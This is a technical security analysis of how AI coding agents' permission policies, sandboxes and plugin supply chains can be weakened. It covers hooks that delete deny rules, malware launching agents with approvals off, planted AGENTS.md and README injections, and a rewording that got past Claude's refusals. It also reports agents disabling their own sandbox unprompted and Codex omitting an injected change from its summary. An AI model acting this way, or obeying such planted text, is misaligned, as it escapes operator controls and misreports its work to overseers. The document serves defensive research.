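A malicious package can pass even when a runtime makes every comparison correctly. For example, an attacker could write a skill that formats invoices and also sends a copy of each one to an outside server. The attacker opens an account, puts the code in a public repository and has a reputable build service package it. The service issues a Build Level 3 attestation, Sigstore links the signature to the attacker's account, and Rekor records it. All of this information is accurate, because the skill did come from that account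 and source code and nobody altered it on the way, but the skill still sends the user's invoices to the attacker.

SLSA's documentation states that its levels don't address producers who intentionally make malicious software, and that they don't measure code quality. The levels also apply to each package separately, so a package with a high level may include libraries that have no SLSA level.

The second problem is a stolen publishing account. An attacker who gets into an honest author's account and can change the source code can add harmful code and start the usual release process. The build service then generates an accurate provenance record showing that it built the package from the official repository. A verifier configured to require that repository and build service will accept the release.

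Provenance helps when an attacker has the password for uploading packages to the registry but can't change the source code or run the build. The attacker can upload a harmful version, but not with a valid attestation from the official build. A runtime that requires the attestation would reject that version. A runtime that only displays a badge when an attestation exists would install it, and the user might not notice that the badge was missing.

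Techzine's *Checkmarx Jenkins plugin compromised in new supply chain attack* reports that in May 2026 a group called TeamPCP gained control of a Jenkins plugin's GitHub repository and put a backdoor into a release that reached users through the official Jenkins Marketplace. The plugin came from Checkmarx, a security company the same group had already attacked in March. Jenkins is a system for building and testing software, not an AI agent, but its plugins spread through a marketplace much as agent packages do. Techzine doesn't report whether the release was signed. If the usual release process signs what it publishes, though, an attacker who controls that process can get a malicious release signed too.

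Checkmarx told users to use only a version from December 2025. A company that had pinned its plugin to that version would not have installed the harmful release. A signature check alone might have let that release through, because it verifies the publisher, and the release came from the publisher's own channel.

Signatures are still useful after an attacker steals an honest publisher's signing identity. Investigators can list every package signed with that identity, and operators can block all of them at once. Without signatures, they would have to work out from the files which packages belong together.

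### Pinning and security fixes

The main objection to pinning is that it blocks fixes as well as harmful releases. Corelight found this when it pinned a community MCP server by installing it once from a lock file. Forty of the server's packages, some with security functions, were older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day.

Waiting for a warning before updating is not enough, because some fixes arrive without one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* describes a flaw in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, that could let a malicious remote MCP server run code on a developer's Windows machine. Pillar Security researchers reported it privately in August 2026. OpenCode's developer, Anomaly, replied that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model, but fixed the flaw on 28 September without an advisory or a CVE number.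 Users on older versions had no notice that they needed to update until Pillar Security published its report on 19 October. In the Plugin4Shell case, a company that had held Claude Code at an old version would likewise have kept the faulty pin check.

Updating everything immediately carries the opposite risk, that of installing a hijacked release. Help Net Security notes that such a release may be available for only minutes or hours before it is removed. A company that updates once a week after a review would avoid most of them, while a launcher that fetches new dependencies whenever it rebuilds its environment can install one by chance. On Corelight's workstation, the assistant started one server 162 times in a week. Most of those launches reused files already on the machine, but it still held 19 different builds of the same release.

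Reviewing updates before installing them avoids both extremes. A program can check every night for new releases and known vulnerabilities without changing what the agents run. When it finds something, it prepares a new lock file, and a reviewer compares it with the current one. For an agent package, the reviewer has to compare the written instructions, tool descriptions, requested permissions and outside addresses, as well as the code. If the reviewer accepts the changes, the company updates the pin, and all its agents move to the same new version.

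An urgent fix can go through this process in a day. James Lagermann, who found the drift at Corelight, told Help Net Security that the servers he maintains are checked for vulnerabilities every night, and that he updates an affected one the next morning with a record of what changed. To test whether freezing works, Corelight started five frozen servers a total of 457 times over two weeks. Each server's package list always matched the one from the day of installation. The test covers a short period at one company, and it doesn't show that the frozen versions were safe.

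Pinning is harder for a small team because someone has to maintain every pinned package. A fixed waiting period is a compromise that takes less work. The team delays ordinary updates for a few days, so that others have time to discover a hijacked release, and speeds up only those that fix a known flaw. The delay is less effective against attacks that go unnoticed for longer than that. The altered Paperclip skills stayed on skills.sh for 22 days, so a one-week wait would not have helped. The team would also have to check a supposed security fix before exempting it, since an attacker can describe a harmful release as urgent.

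Larger organisations can review plugins once for everybody. GitHub (2026) lets enterprise administrators set the plugin marketplaces for all their Copilot CLI users in one central file, and the client applies the settings automatically. Users can't override a marketplace that the organisation manages, according to its plugin reference. A company can therefore run its own marketplace, pin each plugin to a commit it has reviewed, and leave automatic updates on. Agents receive a new version soon after the company changes the pin, and the plugin's author can't push one to them directly. This still relies on the client checking that the files it obtained belong to the pinned commit.

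## Weakening a policy by rewriting its rules

A plugin can pass every hash and signature check and still contain a hook that answers approval prompts. Each answer should settle only one request, such as whether the agent may run a particular command. Deciding which rules apply to later requests is a separate power, which access-control systems have long reserved for administrators.

A "don't ask again" answer both decides the current call and changes the policy for later ones. This matters less when the operator gives the answer, because the operator has the power to do both anyway. But long or unattended sessions produce more prompts than most people want to answer, so operators hand the job to security plugins, approval services or phone apps, which Fei and colleagues call answering parties. According to Anthropic's reference on hooks, a hook can allow a call, deny it, refer it to the user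 or defer it, and it can also rewrite the call's input. If hooks disagree, a denial takes precedence. These powers apply only to the current call, but Fei and colleagues found that an answer in Claude Code can also carry changes to the policy.

### An answer that deletes a rule

Suppose an operator sets a deny rule that stops the agent from reading a password file, turns on the strict sandbox, and lets a remote service answer permission prompts. The service has no access to the operator's files. When the agent asks to run an unrelated command, the service approves it and attaches a change that deletes the deny rule. The runtime saves this change to the operator's settings, so the agent can read the file in that session and in later ones, even after the service disconnects. The sandbox also stops protecting the file, because it builds its limits from the same deny rules.

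Claude Code's filter examines changes that add or replace allow rules, but it lets deletions of deny rules through. This is backwards for the permission check, where adding an allow rule can't release a forbidden call but deleting a deny rule can. Anthropic documents that an answer cannot override a deny rule. This is true, but it doesn't protect against a call once the rule forbidding it has been deleted.

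Fei and colleagues tested several routes by which an answer can reach the runtime. On each route, the agent read the protected file in all six runs when the answer included the deletion, and in none when it was a plain approval. When two live Claude models chose their own calls, the file was read in 24 of 24 runs with the deletion and 0 of 24 with a plain approval. A rule in managed settings stayed in place because no answer can write there. The researchers ran the tests on their own Linux machines and don't report anyone exploiting the flaw.

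A party trusted to approve commands can also rewrite them, which might already let it do plenty of harm. Fei and colleagues tested this. Two rewritten commands exposed the file when the sandbox was off, but none of the three they tried did so under the strict sandbox. The deletion worked in both settings. The service could get a later command to send it the file by combining the deletion with added permission to contact its own address, but neither change was enough alone.

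The operator would have trouble finding out afterwards. When the researchers deleted the same rule through an answer and with a local script, the session logs of the two runs had the same 87 fields. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's permissions dialog shows which settings file each rule comes from. But it doesn't show who or what wrote the rule, and it doesn't list deleted rules. Claude Code names the plugin behind a hook's prompt, but not the plugin behind a saved rule.

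### Who can send such an answer

Many people answer prompts through a relay, a tool that forwards the prompts to a phone, a web page or a chat. Fei and colleagues read the code of 70 relays for Claude Code, including Anthropic's Remote Control and the open-source tools above a popularity threshold.

| What the remote side can send | Relays |
|---|---|
| Only a decision on the request | 37 |
| A choice among rule changes that the runtime or relay suggests | 25 |
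| Rule changes it writes itself, including deletions of deny rules | 5 |
| Unclear from the code | 3 |

One of the five, Remote Control, lets the claude.ai website and mobile app answer for a session on the user's own computer, so anyone who takes over their claude.ai account could change the rules on that computer. The other four are open-source projects with more than 40,000 GitHub stars in total, and the researchers carried out the deletion through the most popular one. The five make up about 7% of the 70 tools, but their share of users may be very different because some relays are far more popular than others.

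### A safety condition for policy changes

To work out which changes a runtime can accept, Fei and colleagues write *R* for a policy and *M*(*R*) for its denied set. This set pairs each refused action with the check that refuses it, and it covers every check that reads the policy. They call these checks readers. Claude Code has four: the permission check, and the sandbox's lists of files that commands may read, files they may write and hosts they may contact.

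A run starts from the operator's policy *R*₀, and each accepted change produces a new policy. The runtime is safe if every policy *R* that any series of answers can reach satisfies

*M*(*R*) ⊇ *M*(*R*₀)

Each check must keep refusing everything it refused under the operator's original policy. Checking single decisions can't guarantee this, because once an action leaves the denied set, the answering party can approve it the next time the agent asks. Adding deny rules never breaks the condition, so a hostile party could still stop the agent from working by adding them, but couldn't gain access that way.

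### When the runtime doesn't record authors

Fei and colleagues prove that a runtime without authorship records, like Claude Code, may accept a change *u* to the current policy *R* only if

*M*(*u*(*R*)) ⊇ *M*(*R*)

This is enough because, if no change removes anything from the denied set, everything denied originally is still denied after any number of changes.

A looser bound would be unsafe because the runtime has only the list of rules. If a plugin asks to delete a deny rule it added earlier, the runtime can't tell whether the plugin or the operator wrote that rule. Deleting it could remove one of the operator's own restrictions, so the runtime has to refuse. The bound is therefore tight, meaning that no safe runtime with the same information can accept more. As a result, a plugin can't lift even a temporary restriction of its own.

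A runtime that checks only the proposed change must refuse every deletion of a deny rule, since any such deletion would weaken some possible policy. If it also checks the current rules, it can accept the deletion of a redundant one, such as a rule protecting a single file in a folder that another rule already protects.

It can be hard to tell whether a deleted rule was redundant, because several remaining rules may together cover everything it covered even though none does so alone. Rules use wildcards, symbols that stand for any text or any single character. With only one kind of wildcard, the remaining rules cover the deleted one only if a single rule does, so the runtime can compare them one at a time. With two or more kinds, the problem is coNP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is true for every assignment of its variables. No known method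 is fast in all cases. The proof turns such a formula into rules. Each wildcard position in the deleted rule represents a variable, and each remaining rule covers the cases that make one part of the formula true. The remaining rules then cover everything the deleted rule covered exactly when the formula is always true.

Claude Code's command rules use one kind of wildcard, but its file rules use three. A runtime can avoid working out whether several rules together cover a deleted rule by accepting the deletion only when a single remaining rule covers it. The runtime will sometimes refuse a harmless change but never accept a harmful one. It also has to make the comparison separately for every set of settings files a session might load, because a rule that lasts for one session can't replace a permanent one.

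### When the runtime records authors

If the runtime labels each rule with its author, it can let parties withdraw their own restrictions. Write *R*ₐ for the rules that author *a* wrote. The runtime may accept a change *u* from party *e* if, for every author *a* other than *e*,

*M*(*u*(*R*)ₐ) ⊇ *M*(*R*ₐ)

In words, *e*'s change must not reduce what anybody else's rules deny.

Fei and colleagues use a duplicated deny rule to show that a simpler test fails. The test would accept a change from *e* if, just before the change, only *e*'s own rules denied each action that the change releases. In their example, the operator's policy contains one rule, *X*, which denies a certain action. A plugin then makes three changes.

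| Plugin's change | Simpler test, one change at a time | Test of each author's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Adds *X*′, an exact copy of *X* | Accepts, since nothing becomes permitted | Accepts, since the operator's rules still deny the action |
| Deletes *X* | Accepts, since *X*′ still denies the action | Refuses, since the operator's rules would no longer deny it |
| Deletes *X*′ | Accepts, since only the plugin's own rule denies the action | Accepts, since *X* is still in place |

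Under the simpler test, each change looks acceptable, but the plugin ends up allowing an action that the operator had denied. By the third change, the policy contains no record of the operator's objection. Testing each author's rules stops the plugin at the second change. A runtime without authorship records would also have kept the action denied, but by refusing the third change.

The labels protect only the parties that they distinguish. If the runtime separates only the operator's rules from everyone else's, the operator's rules are safe, but one plugin can delete the deny rules that a security plugin added. If each party has its own label, the runtime can avoid comparing wildcards by accepting a deletion only when the deleted rule carries the sender's label. In the researchers' simulation, this test was about a hundred times faster than the filters that compare rules, although it refuses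 some harmless edits of other parties' rules. The parties must not be able to alter the labels, or a plugin could claim the operator's rules as its own.

Labels also let a runtime remove one source's rules without affecting the rest. Gemini CLI tags each rule an extension contributes with the extension's name and deletes exactly those rules when the extension stops.

### Allow rules that open the sandbox

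Refusing deletions of deny rules doesn't fully protect a policy, because adding an allow rule can also shrink the set of hosts it denies. The effect of an allow rule depends on which component applies it. In the permission check, an allow rule for a website is harmless if a deny rule also matches. Claude Code's network sandbox instead uses such rules as its list of permitted hosts and blocks everything else, so adding a host to the list unblocks it.

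In Fei and colleagues' experiments, one added rule let a command send a project file to the remote service, and another let a command write outside the project. A trial repair that refused only changes to deny rules still allowed both actions in all six runs, but a repair that accounted for every reader prevented them.

Once any party adds a host, the sandbox admits it for everyone, so recording who wrote the rule doesn't preserve the operator's implicit refusal. The runtime has to refuse the addition or save it only as a session rule, which Claude Code's sandbox ignores. It could also take the list of hosts from managed settings, which no answer can change.

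In two other systems in the study, a second component that reads the rules has a similar weakness. In Codex, the researchers saved an approval for one programming language's interpreter. Codex still blocked a deletion that the operator had forbidden, but the next command using that interpreter ran outside the sandbox and sent a project file to another machine. When the researchers approved the same command once without saving the approval, it ran inside the sandbox. In Gemini CLI, after an approval for a shell command is saved, that command's later requests for network access are granted without a prompt.

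### Saved answers that outrank a refusal

When a party answers "always" to a permission request, some runtimes write a new policy rule. The party never sends a policy change, so a filter on policy changes would not catch this. The risk depends on how many calls the rule covers and whether it overrides the operator's deny rules.

Suppose that the highest-ranked matching rule decides and that a deny rule wins ties. Let *c* be the approved call, *g*(*c*) the set of calls that the saved rule covers, *D* the set of ranks that the operator's deny rules have, and *π*ₖ the rank of the *k*th saved answer. Fei and colleagues prove that saving answers is safe for every such policy exactly when

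*π*ₖ ≤ min *D* for every *k*, or *g*(*c*) = {*c*} for every *c*

The runtime must therefore either give saved answers no higher priority than the lowest-priority deny rule, or save permission only for the call it asked about.

Version 1.19 of the open-source agent opencode let the last matching rule win and placed saved answers after the operator's rules. If a user answered "always" to a request to delete one log file, opencode saved permission for every use of the delete command, which overrode the operator's ban on deleting whole folders. Gemini CLI can save answers permanently if the operator turns that on, and it gives them priority 950, while user rules can go up to 999. Approving one Git command then permits all Git commands, including one that the operator had denied at a lower priority. According to the theorem, the deny rule needs a priority of at least 950 to block the command,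 and the measurements agreed. The forbidden command ran in all six runs with the deny rule at 949 and in none at 950.

Even without an attacker, an operator who answers "always" to a harmless request can unknowingly cancel a deny rule. VS Code's Copilot agent and the permission checks of Codex and Claude Code avoid this problem because a denial always overrides a permission, however broad the saved rule. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also offers to save an approval only when the prompt can show everything the saved rule would allow.

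### Thirteen designs in ten systems

If the theory is right, a few facts about a design should be enough to predict whether the operator's restrictions survive: what another party can change, how each check combines matching rules, whether the runtime records authors, and, for saved answers, their rank. Fei and colleagues predicted the outcome for thirteen designs in ten systems and compared their predictions with what each system does.

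| Design | What another party can change | Do the operator's restrictions survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, default answers | Any rule outside managed settings | No |
| Claude Code, managed settings | Nothing | Yes |
| Claude Code, session-only answers | Additions for one session | Yes |
| Gemini CLI, extensions | Their own labelled deny and ask rules | Yes |
| Progent | Changes that only narrow the policy | Yes |
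| Goose | A tool's permission level | No |
| Copilot SDK | The list of denied actions | No |
| VS Code's Copilot agent | Saved allow rules, which never beat a deny rule | Yes |
| Codex | Saved allow rules, with the strictest match winning | In the permission check, but not in the sandbox |
| opencode 1.19 | Saved allow rules, with the last match winning | No |
| Gemini CLI, saved answers | Saved allow rules at priority 950 | No |
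| DeepSeek Harness | The service that approves requests | No |
| Koishi, a chatbot framework | The code that checks a permission | No |

All thirteen predictions were correct. The researchers ran nine of the designs and checked the other four by reading the source code or policy model. Five of the predictions are the strongest evidence because the researchers wrote them down before running the systems and so could not have adjusted them to fit the results.

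Eight of the thirteen designs lose a restriction somewhere, but that doesn't show how common the flaw is, because the researchers kept only those of fourteen runtimes in which another party can answer prompts and change something that later decisions depend on, then added Progent. Five of the fourteen, including Cline and OpenHands, let only the operator answer prompts.

The researchers also compared seven possible filters in 20,000 random runs of a model of Claude Code's settings. In each run, three parties sent a total of six changes. The four filters that are safe according to the theory kept every restriction. Claude Code's actual behaviour lost at least one in more than half the runs, and the filter that protects only deny rules lost one in more than a third. These fractions depend on how the researchers generated the rules and changes, so they don't measure the danger to a real operator.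 The runs are more useful for finding mistakes in an implementation. For example, when the safe filters looked for redundant rules across all settings files at once, instead of separately for each kind of session, the operator lost a restriction in 238 runs with one version and 51 with another.

### The repair and what it costs

Answers reach Claude Code by several routes, but a single step applies and saves all the changes they carry. Fei and colleagues put a check at that step. It stops an answering party from deleting or replacing deny rules, and from adding allow rules that the sandbox reads. Other allow rules still go through. If the check blocks a change, the runtime rejects the whole answer, including the approval, because applying only the rest would mean acting on an answer that nobody gave. The operator's rules and the sandbox stayed in force in all 42 runs on modified copies of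 Claude Code.

The researchers searched 2,227 plugins from Anthropic's community marketplace to estimate what the repair would break. Of these, 253 had a hook that could answer a prompt, so a ban on outside answers would break many plugins, including security tools. Only two plugins sent policy changes. Both chose from changes the runtime had suggested, and in tests these were temporary changes that the repair still permits.

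The restriction is probably more inconvenient for people who use relays. If a user approves a website "always" from a phone, the sandbox would open to it only for that session, because the runtime can't distinguish the user's answer from anyone else's.

The basic repair keeps the operator's refusals but not all of the prompts, since an answer can still save an allow rule that suppresses a prompt in later sessions. Fei and colleagues propose a stricter test for operators who want to keep the prompts too. It ranks the outcomes for each call from allow through prompt to deny, and rejects any saved change that makes any call's outcome less strict. Under this test, additions from an answering party last only for the session. Claude Code already contains a mode that works in much the same way, but no route uses it, and it would break the two plugins.

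Fei and colleagues report no response from Anthropic. The deletion still worked on version 2.1.327, the latest when they wrote in November 2026. Anthropic's changelog for 30 October to 10 November lists no fix for this among its additions and changes. That is weak evidence that the flaw remains, because the page collapses long lists of bug fixes and Anthropic had also left its Plugin4Shell fix out of the public release notes. Opencode's security policy calls its permission system a usability feature, not a security boundary, but its development version has since adopted a safe way of saving answers.

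Until this is fixed, operators can keep important deny rules in managed settings or in a settings file passed on the command line, because an answer can't change the rules in either place. They can also restrict the sandbox to hosts listed in managed settings and choose a relay that sends only decisions.

Other runtimes may soon copy the design. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, documents hooks that accept the same kinds of policy change as Claude Code's hooks. Its software reads these changes but doesn't save them yet, so its developers could add the check before any answer can alter a stored rule.

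### Progent's check on policy updates

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that a runtime can compare whole policies before accepting a change. It addresses a different attacker, someone who hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. Progent uses a language model to write a policy for each task and revise it as the agent learns more, so hidden instructions could influence the policy itself.

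In one example, a user asks the agent to do what a certain email says. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to Slack, so the model proposes permission to read mail and post to Slack. Progent requires approval because this widens the policy. When the agent later learns the user's Slack name, the model proposes allowing posts only to that name. This narrows the policy, so Progent applies it automatically. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model follows it and proposes permission to send email, Progent treats this as another widening and holds it for approval.

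Progent doesn't ask a language model whether a change is safe. It writes *A*(*P*) for the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, and accepts a new policy *P*′ without approval only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions, searches for a call that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. If no such call exists, the change is a narrowing. Progent blocks every call that no rule allows, so a smaller allowed set means a larger denied set. For a runtime with one reader, this matches Fei and colleagues' condition for runtimes without authorship records. They suggest that solvers could also help with Claude Code's file rules. The problem is still hard in the worst case, so a runtime would have to refuse a change if the solver didn't finish in time.

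On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, banking, travel and Slack, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues set the system to approve every widening, to simulate a careless user, so this result is only weak evidence of how well the solver's check works. Most of the reduction came from the first policy, which lowered the rate to 2.5% without any updates. Refusing every widening worked better than approving every one, and a human reviewer reduced successful attacks to zero. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so the reviewer's workload was small.

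*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for relying on a model to ignore malicious instructions when it updates the policy. The criticism seems to concern an earlier version, since it describes two prompts as the safeguard and doesn't mention the solver. In the current version, a deceived model can propose a wider policy but can't apply it. But the criticism still holds if the operator has turned on automatic approval.

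Operators can also give Progent fixed rules that hold for every task. Shi and colleagues state that combining these rules with a task's policy never allows a call that the fixed rules don't allow. But their algorithm only guarantees that calls the fixed rules explicitly forbid stay blocked. A call that the fixed rules don't mention passes to the task's policy, which may allow it.

The solver's guarantee also resets after each approval, because Progent compares later changes with the newly accepted policy rather than the operator's original. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that users may approve a wider policy by mistake. If an operator let a remote service approve wider policies, that service would have the same power over the rules as the parties that answer Claude Code's prompts. It therefore makes sense for operators to delegate ordinary prompts but handle these approvals themselves.

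## Weakening a policy through modes, settings files and startup options

A runtime can enforce less than the operator intended even if it refuses every unauthorised change to its rules, including changes attached to approvals. The deny rules stay unchanged in their file, but a startup option can switch off the prompts, another file can set a weaker policy, or the runtime may never load the rules.

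| Mechanism | Who controls the input | When the runtime reads it | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup option | Whoever starts the agent, including other software on the machine | At launch | That session |
| Project's settings file | Anyone who can write to the project | When the agent opens the folder | As long as the file stays in the folder |
| Settings file the agent can write | Anyone whose text the agent reads and follows | At once or at the next launch, depending on the product | Until somebody finds and removes the change |
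| Failed policy load | Anyone who can damage or block the policy, or nobody, if it fails by accident | At launch or when the policy refreshes | Until a load succeeds |

### Startup options that switch approvals off

Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q each have a startup option that makes the agent act without asking for approval. The option suits unattended jobs, ideally in a container that holds no credentials or other valuable data. The runtime can't distinguish a developer's use of the option from another program's, because a program the developer runs has the developer's privileges.

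Malware used these options in August 2025, after an attacker got into the release process of Nx, a build tool with about 6 million installs a week. According to the project's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), an automated check on the titles of proposed code changes also executed any commands written in a title. The attacker used this to steal the token Nx used to publish on npm. The first malicious version appeared at 6:32 pm Eastern time on 26 August, and npm removed the affected versions of the main package at 10:44 pm. Some victims had no projects that used Nx, but they had an editor extension, Nx Console, that installed the newest release just to check its version number.

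During installation, the malicious versions ran a script that collected environment variables and access tokens. The script also looked for the three agents. If it found any, it started them with approvals off and told them to list files that might contain secrets. It then published the results in a public repository under the victim's GitHub account. StepSecurity called this the first known case of malware using developers' AI command-line tools.

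The agents were not very effective in the attack. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* draws on data from more than a thousand victims, about half of whom had at least one of the agents installed. The agents' part of the attack succeeded in under a quarter of cases. Many agents searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets in the 20,000 leaked files, while the whole attack exposed over 2,000.

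Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Gemini's default restriction to the working folder stopped almost a quarter of its runs, and some Claude runs failed because the option needed an approval that the user had never given. The refusals are the least dependable of these obstacles because the attacker could reword the request, which has no effect on a folder restriction. The attacker did so twice in about two hours. In one new version, the attacker claimed to be running an authorised penetration test, which led to more refusals.

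Requiring acceptance also helps, but malware with the user's privileges may be able to forge the record of it if the runtime keeps that record in the user's own files. The restriction is better placed in a file that an administrator controls. In Claude Code, a managed deny rule against reading credential files would still apply to an agent that malware had started with approvals off. The rule would not have stopped the Nx script from reading those files directly.

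The weaker mode lasted only as long as each agent process, but almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had removed the repositories that exposed them. In a later phase, the attacker made more than 6,700 private repositories public. Nx now publishes to npm directly from its build system, without a stored token, and a person has to approve each release with a second factor. It also removed the version check from Nx Console.

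### Settings files that come with a project

A project's settings file can do the same damage without any malware already on the machine, as long as the developer opens a folder that somebody else prepared. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* reports three flaws that the security company Check Point found in Claude Code. In one, a setting in the project's file ran the attacker's command as soon as the agent opened the project. In another, a project file started a malicious MCP server without a warning. The third let an attacker route the developer's session through another server and capture login details. Anthropic has fixed all three.

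CVE-2025-59536 is a flaw in Claude Code versions before 1.0.111 that could let a project's code run before the user had accepted the startup dialog asking whether to trust the folder. The user therefore had no chance to refuse before the code ran. The fix makes Claude Code wait for the user's answer before running project code.

Of the three settings in Check Point's examples, one named a command, another named a server, and the third affected where the session's traffic went. None was an allow rule, so a runtime that filters only the permission section of a project's settings file would miss all three. Claude Code waits for the developer's trust before applying a project's allow rules, and that wait has to extend to every setting that can start a program or redirect traffic.

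Code editors have the same exposure. Google Cloud describes a project task file that leads to outside code being downloaded and run when someone opens the folder in an editor such as VS Code. An analyst at its subsidiary Mandiant confirmed that the file was malicious. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* reports a flaw in several agents that works only if a project arrives with its .git directory already inside, for example in a zip file or on a shared drive. Git keeps a repository's local settings in that directory, and cloning doesn't copy them. Claude Code, Cursor and Goose had patches when Manifold Security published its findings, although a second method still worked in Claude Code. Codex and three other agents were still vulnerable.

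Once a runtime waits for the user to answer the trust prompt, much depends on the answer. Gal Weizman of Forever Security, a company that monitors coding agents, told Help Net Security that the prompt "provides zero protection to the user", because an agent is unusable in an untrusted project and everyone accepts. His company had reported ways for a local file in a project to read the rest of the disk through the browsers built into coding tools. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft declined the reports on the ground that the user had trusted the folder. However, Anthropic accepted a report that another company, Noma Security, filed a day after Forever's.

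The trust prompt gives some protection, since a developer who only wants to look at suspicious code can answer no. But it asks one question about a whole folder, usually before the developer knows what is in it. If the runtime saves the answer, it may also cover settings that arrive with the next update. A runtime could do better by listing the commands, servers and addresses that the project would add, and asking again when the list changes.

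Tighter control of settings files wouldn't cover instructions in ordinary text. The Hacker News (2026) describes an attack that puts its instructions in the project's README, which does not trigger Claude Code's folder warning. When a developer asks for a security test of the project, the agent reads the README, mistakes the attacker's script for part of the test and runs it. Anthropic had released three patches for malicious settings files in the previous six months, and this attack avoids all of them. It works only in modes where the agent can run a script without asking a person, so controls on settings files protect operators less if they have chosen such a mode.

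A web link can also supply a setting. In CVE-2026-25253, OpenClaw's control page took the address of its gateway (the program that runs the agent) from the link, connected to it without asking the user, and sent it the user's access token. An attacker who got someone to open a prepared link could take the token, connect to the real gateway and change its sandbox and tool policies. Those changes could remain in place after the visit. Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw by asking the user to confirm a new address.

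### Settings files the agent can write

An attacker doesn't need to supply a settings file if they can get the agent to write one. An early example is CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub Copilot. The official record describes only a command injection flaw that lets an attacker run code on the user's machine. Johann Rehberger, one of the researchers who reported it, explained that Copilot could edit project files without approval, including the file containing the setting that turned approvals off. Hidden instructions in the material Copilot read could make Copilot change that setting and then run commands. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its August 2025 security updates.

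*Markdown Is the New Executable*, which Forever Security published on 22 October 2026, describes a case of the same weakness with a file that applies to the whole computer. The company's software had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a malicious npm package, and the company traced the instruction to install it to a file called AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder. Developers use files with this name to give coding agents instructions about a project. Nobody knows how this one got there, but a website can save a file to Downloads without a click, and operating systems don't treat plain text as a program that needs approval.

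The file was 13 KB long and looked like routine engineering guidelines. Forever's researchers found that Codex refused a short request to install the package but usually followed the long document. Codex added a tool server called "project tools" to its own settings before starting on the user's task, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026). Those settings apply to every project, so later sessions in other folders also loaded the attacker's server, and deleting AGENTS.md would not have removed it.

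Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, on an isolated machine. Codex follows the planted instructions only in a trusted folder, and Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there. Forever, a company that sells monitoring for agents, reports that about half of its customers run an agent in Downloads, though its customers may not be typical.

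The researchers also wrote a version for Claude Code, which was harder to fool. Their file described a new server address as a company's internal gateway, and Claude Code saved the address in about half of the tests. Requests to the model then went to the researchers' server, along with the user's login token, which was enough to take over the account. The next time Claude Code started in that folder, the server could send fake model responses instructing the agent to run commands outside the sandbox. In about a fifth of tests, the researchers could run code within the same session.

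Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that obeys its instruction file is working as intended. This argument is reasonable for reading the file but much less so for changing the settings. No coding task in a Downloads folder requires the agent to register a tool server for the entire machine, and a runtime can require a person's approval for that regardless of the agent's instructions. The approval has to cover every way of writing the settings file, because if only the agent's editing tool requires it, a shell command can make the same change without approval.

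Codex has part of this protection. It makes its settings folders inside a project read-only but leaves AGENTS.md writable, according to *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (Vaughan, 2026). The file that changed in Forever's tests was in the user's home folder, outside any project. Neither news account includes the approval mode or sandbox used in the Codex tests, so it is unclear how many of the normal protections the attack bypassed.

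A writable instruction file also lets other software influence the agent. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a malicious code library wrote an AGENTS.md while Codex was setting up a project. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the program and left the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this adds little risk beyond that of a compromised library, which can already run code. That is fair with regard to machine access, but the instruction file also let the library influence code that the agent wrote for someone else to review. The risk is higher when nobody is watching. Waizman (2026), in *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md*, found that Codex's non-interactive mode silently follows such a file before starting on the user's request.

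Instruction files can make the model less likely to refuse, though they don't change the runtime's policy by themselves. ETN describes an attacker who used Claude Code to break into the systems of nine Mexican government agencies. Claude refused at first, so the attacker put instructions for penetration testing in the project's instruction file, and every later session loaded them.

Sometimes an agent weakens its own limits without being told to. In Forever's test of Cursor, a web page hid a command behind a harmless-looking button, and the user approved it with one keypress. When the sandbox blocked the command, the agent sometimes switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had suggested doing so. Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October, according to Help Net Security. A sandbox doesn't reliably contain an agent that can choose to leave it, so the runtime should treat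 leaving as a separate request that the approval of a command doesn't cover. Keeping the policy where the agent can't reach it is more reliable.

### A compatibility note that weakened encryption

Requiring approval for a settings change helps only if the reviewer can recognise a bad change. *Nothing Breaks* (Han, 2026) tested how an agent handles a change that comes with a sensible reason. The agent had permission to edit the setting, which was on a server rather than in an agent runtime.

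The server's configuration lists the methods it may use to agree on an encryption key with a client. One of them is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Without that method on the list, the server falls back on an older one that is safe today, but anyone who records the traffic now may be able to read it later. The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, received a document with a compatibility note. The note claimed that the newer method caused connection failures with older clients and recommended the older method until someone fixed the problem.

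The agent removed the stronger method in all 40 episodes. It removed the method in none of the 40 control episodes, where it received a document of the same length and style without a recommendation. A fixed program checked the resulting configuration, so the count doesn't depend on the agent's own report or another model's assessment.

Han also tested whether agents make this mistake without an attacker. Across 180 episodes with either ordinary maintenance requests or no request involving encryption, the agent removed the stronger method five times (2.8%). The note therefore worked by providing a reason to make the change. An explicit instruction to disregard previous instructions failed in all 20 attempts.

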